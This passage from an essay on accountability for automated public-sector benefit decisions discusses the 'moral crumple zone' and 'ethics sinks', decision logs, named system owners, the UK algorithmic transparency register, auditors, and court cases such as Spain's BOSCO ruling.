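| The data | Source agency | The tax authority keeps the €1,800 on record after the employer has withdrawn it |
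| The use of correct data | Receiving agency | The benefits agency treats a yearly average as monthly income |
| The rule or model | Receiving agency towards claimants; supplier towards the agency | The supplier's program leaves out a type of income that the contract told it to include |
| The individual decision | Reviewing official, if the official could have changed it | The official ignores a letter in which the employer admits the mistake |
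| The decision to deploy or change the system | Senior owner | A director launches the match without enough reviewers |

Anna should not have to work out which row applies to her. The benefits agency made the decision, so it should correct the decision and repay her. It should then settle with the tax authority or the supplier, since the agency, not Anna, chose to rely on them.

The law in several countries broadly takes this view. Ferrari Zumbini reports that Spanish law attributes an automated decision to the public authority even if no official took part. Dutch agencies use standard contract clauses that leave final responsibility with them but require the supplier to provide documentation and allow human intervention. In Estonia, an agency is responsible for the parameters it gives a system, and officials can breach their duties just by choosing an algorithm that is too opaque or unreliable.

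### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents in aviation and nuclear power, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the passengers, this person shields the system and its designers from most of the blame.

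Officials who approve a machine's output can easily be held responsible for a process they have little influence over. HMRC's temporary staff made each of the Child Benefit suspensions in 2025, but others had decided that the staff would work without the payroll evidence. An inquiry into only who had suspended a payment would have identified the staff, who had the least influence over the process.

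Taking officials' names off decisions would not solve this, because claimants would then have nobody to hold to account. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that only people can carry responsibility, because accountability works through penalties that the responsible party wants to avoid. An official cares about losing a job or a promotion. A programmer can make software respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove that response. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if responsibility disappears because people wrongly attribute it to a machine. They think ethics sinks result from choices about technology and organisation, so an agency can avoid them.

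A named decision-maker also keeps the agency answerable in practice, because somebody has to be able to explain the decision, and that person's superiors answer to a minister or another elected politician. If courts read the Italian rule that a person is solely responsible for a decision as meaning the official who signs it, the rule could create the problem Elish describes. To avoid that, they would also need to hold the agency responsible for choosing and setting up the system.

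The two positions are compatible, since an official can answer for a decision without taking the blame for everything that led to it. Schmitz and Bryson cite Elish's warning and want lines of accountability to be both clear and just. They also want officials to be able to verify that a system works, which they think is always feasible if people can read its inputs and outputs. For example, an official can compare two documents to check whether an AI system has correctly highlighted the points in dispute.

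This is too optimistic when an official has only a few minutes to check the summary of a long file. A fairer test is whether the official had the power, information and time to change the outcome. If not, responsibility belongs to whoever organised the work that way.

### Tools for holding agencies to account

A decision log can show whether an official passes that test if it records both what was on the official's screen and which button they pressed. Caputo proposes that American agencies also keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions, as part of the record that courts review. With the log and the dossier, a judge could find out which version of a model handled a claim and what the agency knew at the time about the model's faults.

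The log will not show who decided to use the system. To make that clear, an agency needs a named senior owner, which HMRC's Child Benefit project lacked. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, keeps an internal register of its AI uses with an accountable owner for each, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* page. But owners change, as they did at Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. It moved accountability for AI from its chief information officer to its chief operating officer and back within three months, according to the tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal* page. An agency should therefore record the owner's name with each approval, so that a complaint about an old decision reaches the person who was in charge at the time.

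An owner's approval means little once the process has changed. The new procedure Caputo proposes for updates to AI models would not have covered HMRC's most damaging change, because HMRC moved a staff check and did not change the matching itself. Agencies also need fresh approval when they change the order of checks, the period the data cover or the staff who do the work.

#### Public registers

The UK has required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The register has grown quickly:

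| Date | Records |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 59 |
| About April 2026 | 125 |
| December 2026 | 161 |

The figures come from Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* on the OECD's AI site, and KBY Technologies' *58% of the UK Government’s New AI Tools Use Large Language Models*. KBY, a technology company, read all 161 records and found that 22 of the 38 new records in 2026 were for tools that use large language models.

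This is progress, but the counts do not give a compliance rate, because the number of tools that should be in the register is unknown. The government kept its promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March of that year. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies, or tools that departments overlooked or adopted later. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also allows exemptions.

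Publishing information does not guarantee that people can use it. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led by the University of Sydney found that many were hard to locate or uninformative (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

Even a good record would not tell Anna whether a particular tool had handled her case. Registers are more useful to advice charities and journalists, who see many similar complaints and can look for a common cause.

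#### Auditors and courts

Auditors can find errors that nobody has complained about. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar whose work on disability benefits Daw and colleagues cite, argues that appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes, so fairness depends on how the agency manages all its cases. However, auditors find only the problems they measure, and federal quality control for SNAP checks whether payments are correct but does not count eligible people who never got through on the phone. Outsiders can sometimes measure what auditors don't. When US senator Elizabeth Warren's office phoned the Social Security Administration every hour, it found waits of 100 minutes, and only half of the calls reached a person.

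Courts can force an agency to act, which auditors usually cannot do. Courts can annul a decision, and in some countries they can order the agency to disclose the software used in making it. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. A ruling about a program can help everyone the program affects, including people who never sued.

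But a court can act only if someone brings a case, and its order is easiest to carry out when the fault has a single cause. In *Barry v. Lyon*, an earlier American case, an automated match had in effect added a condition for food assistance that federal law did not contain, and the state could comply by switching off the match. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, the judge could order Missouri to give applicants a real opportunity to have their interview, but the state still had to find the staff, shorten the calls or reduce the number of interviews.
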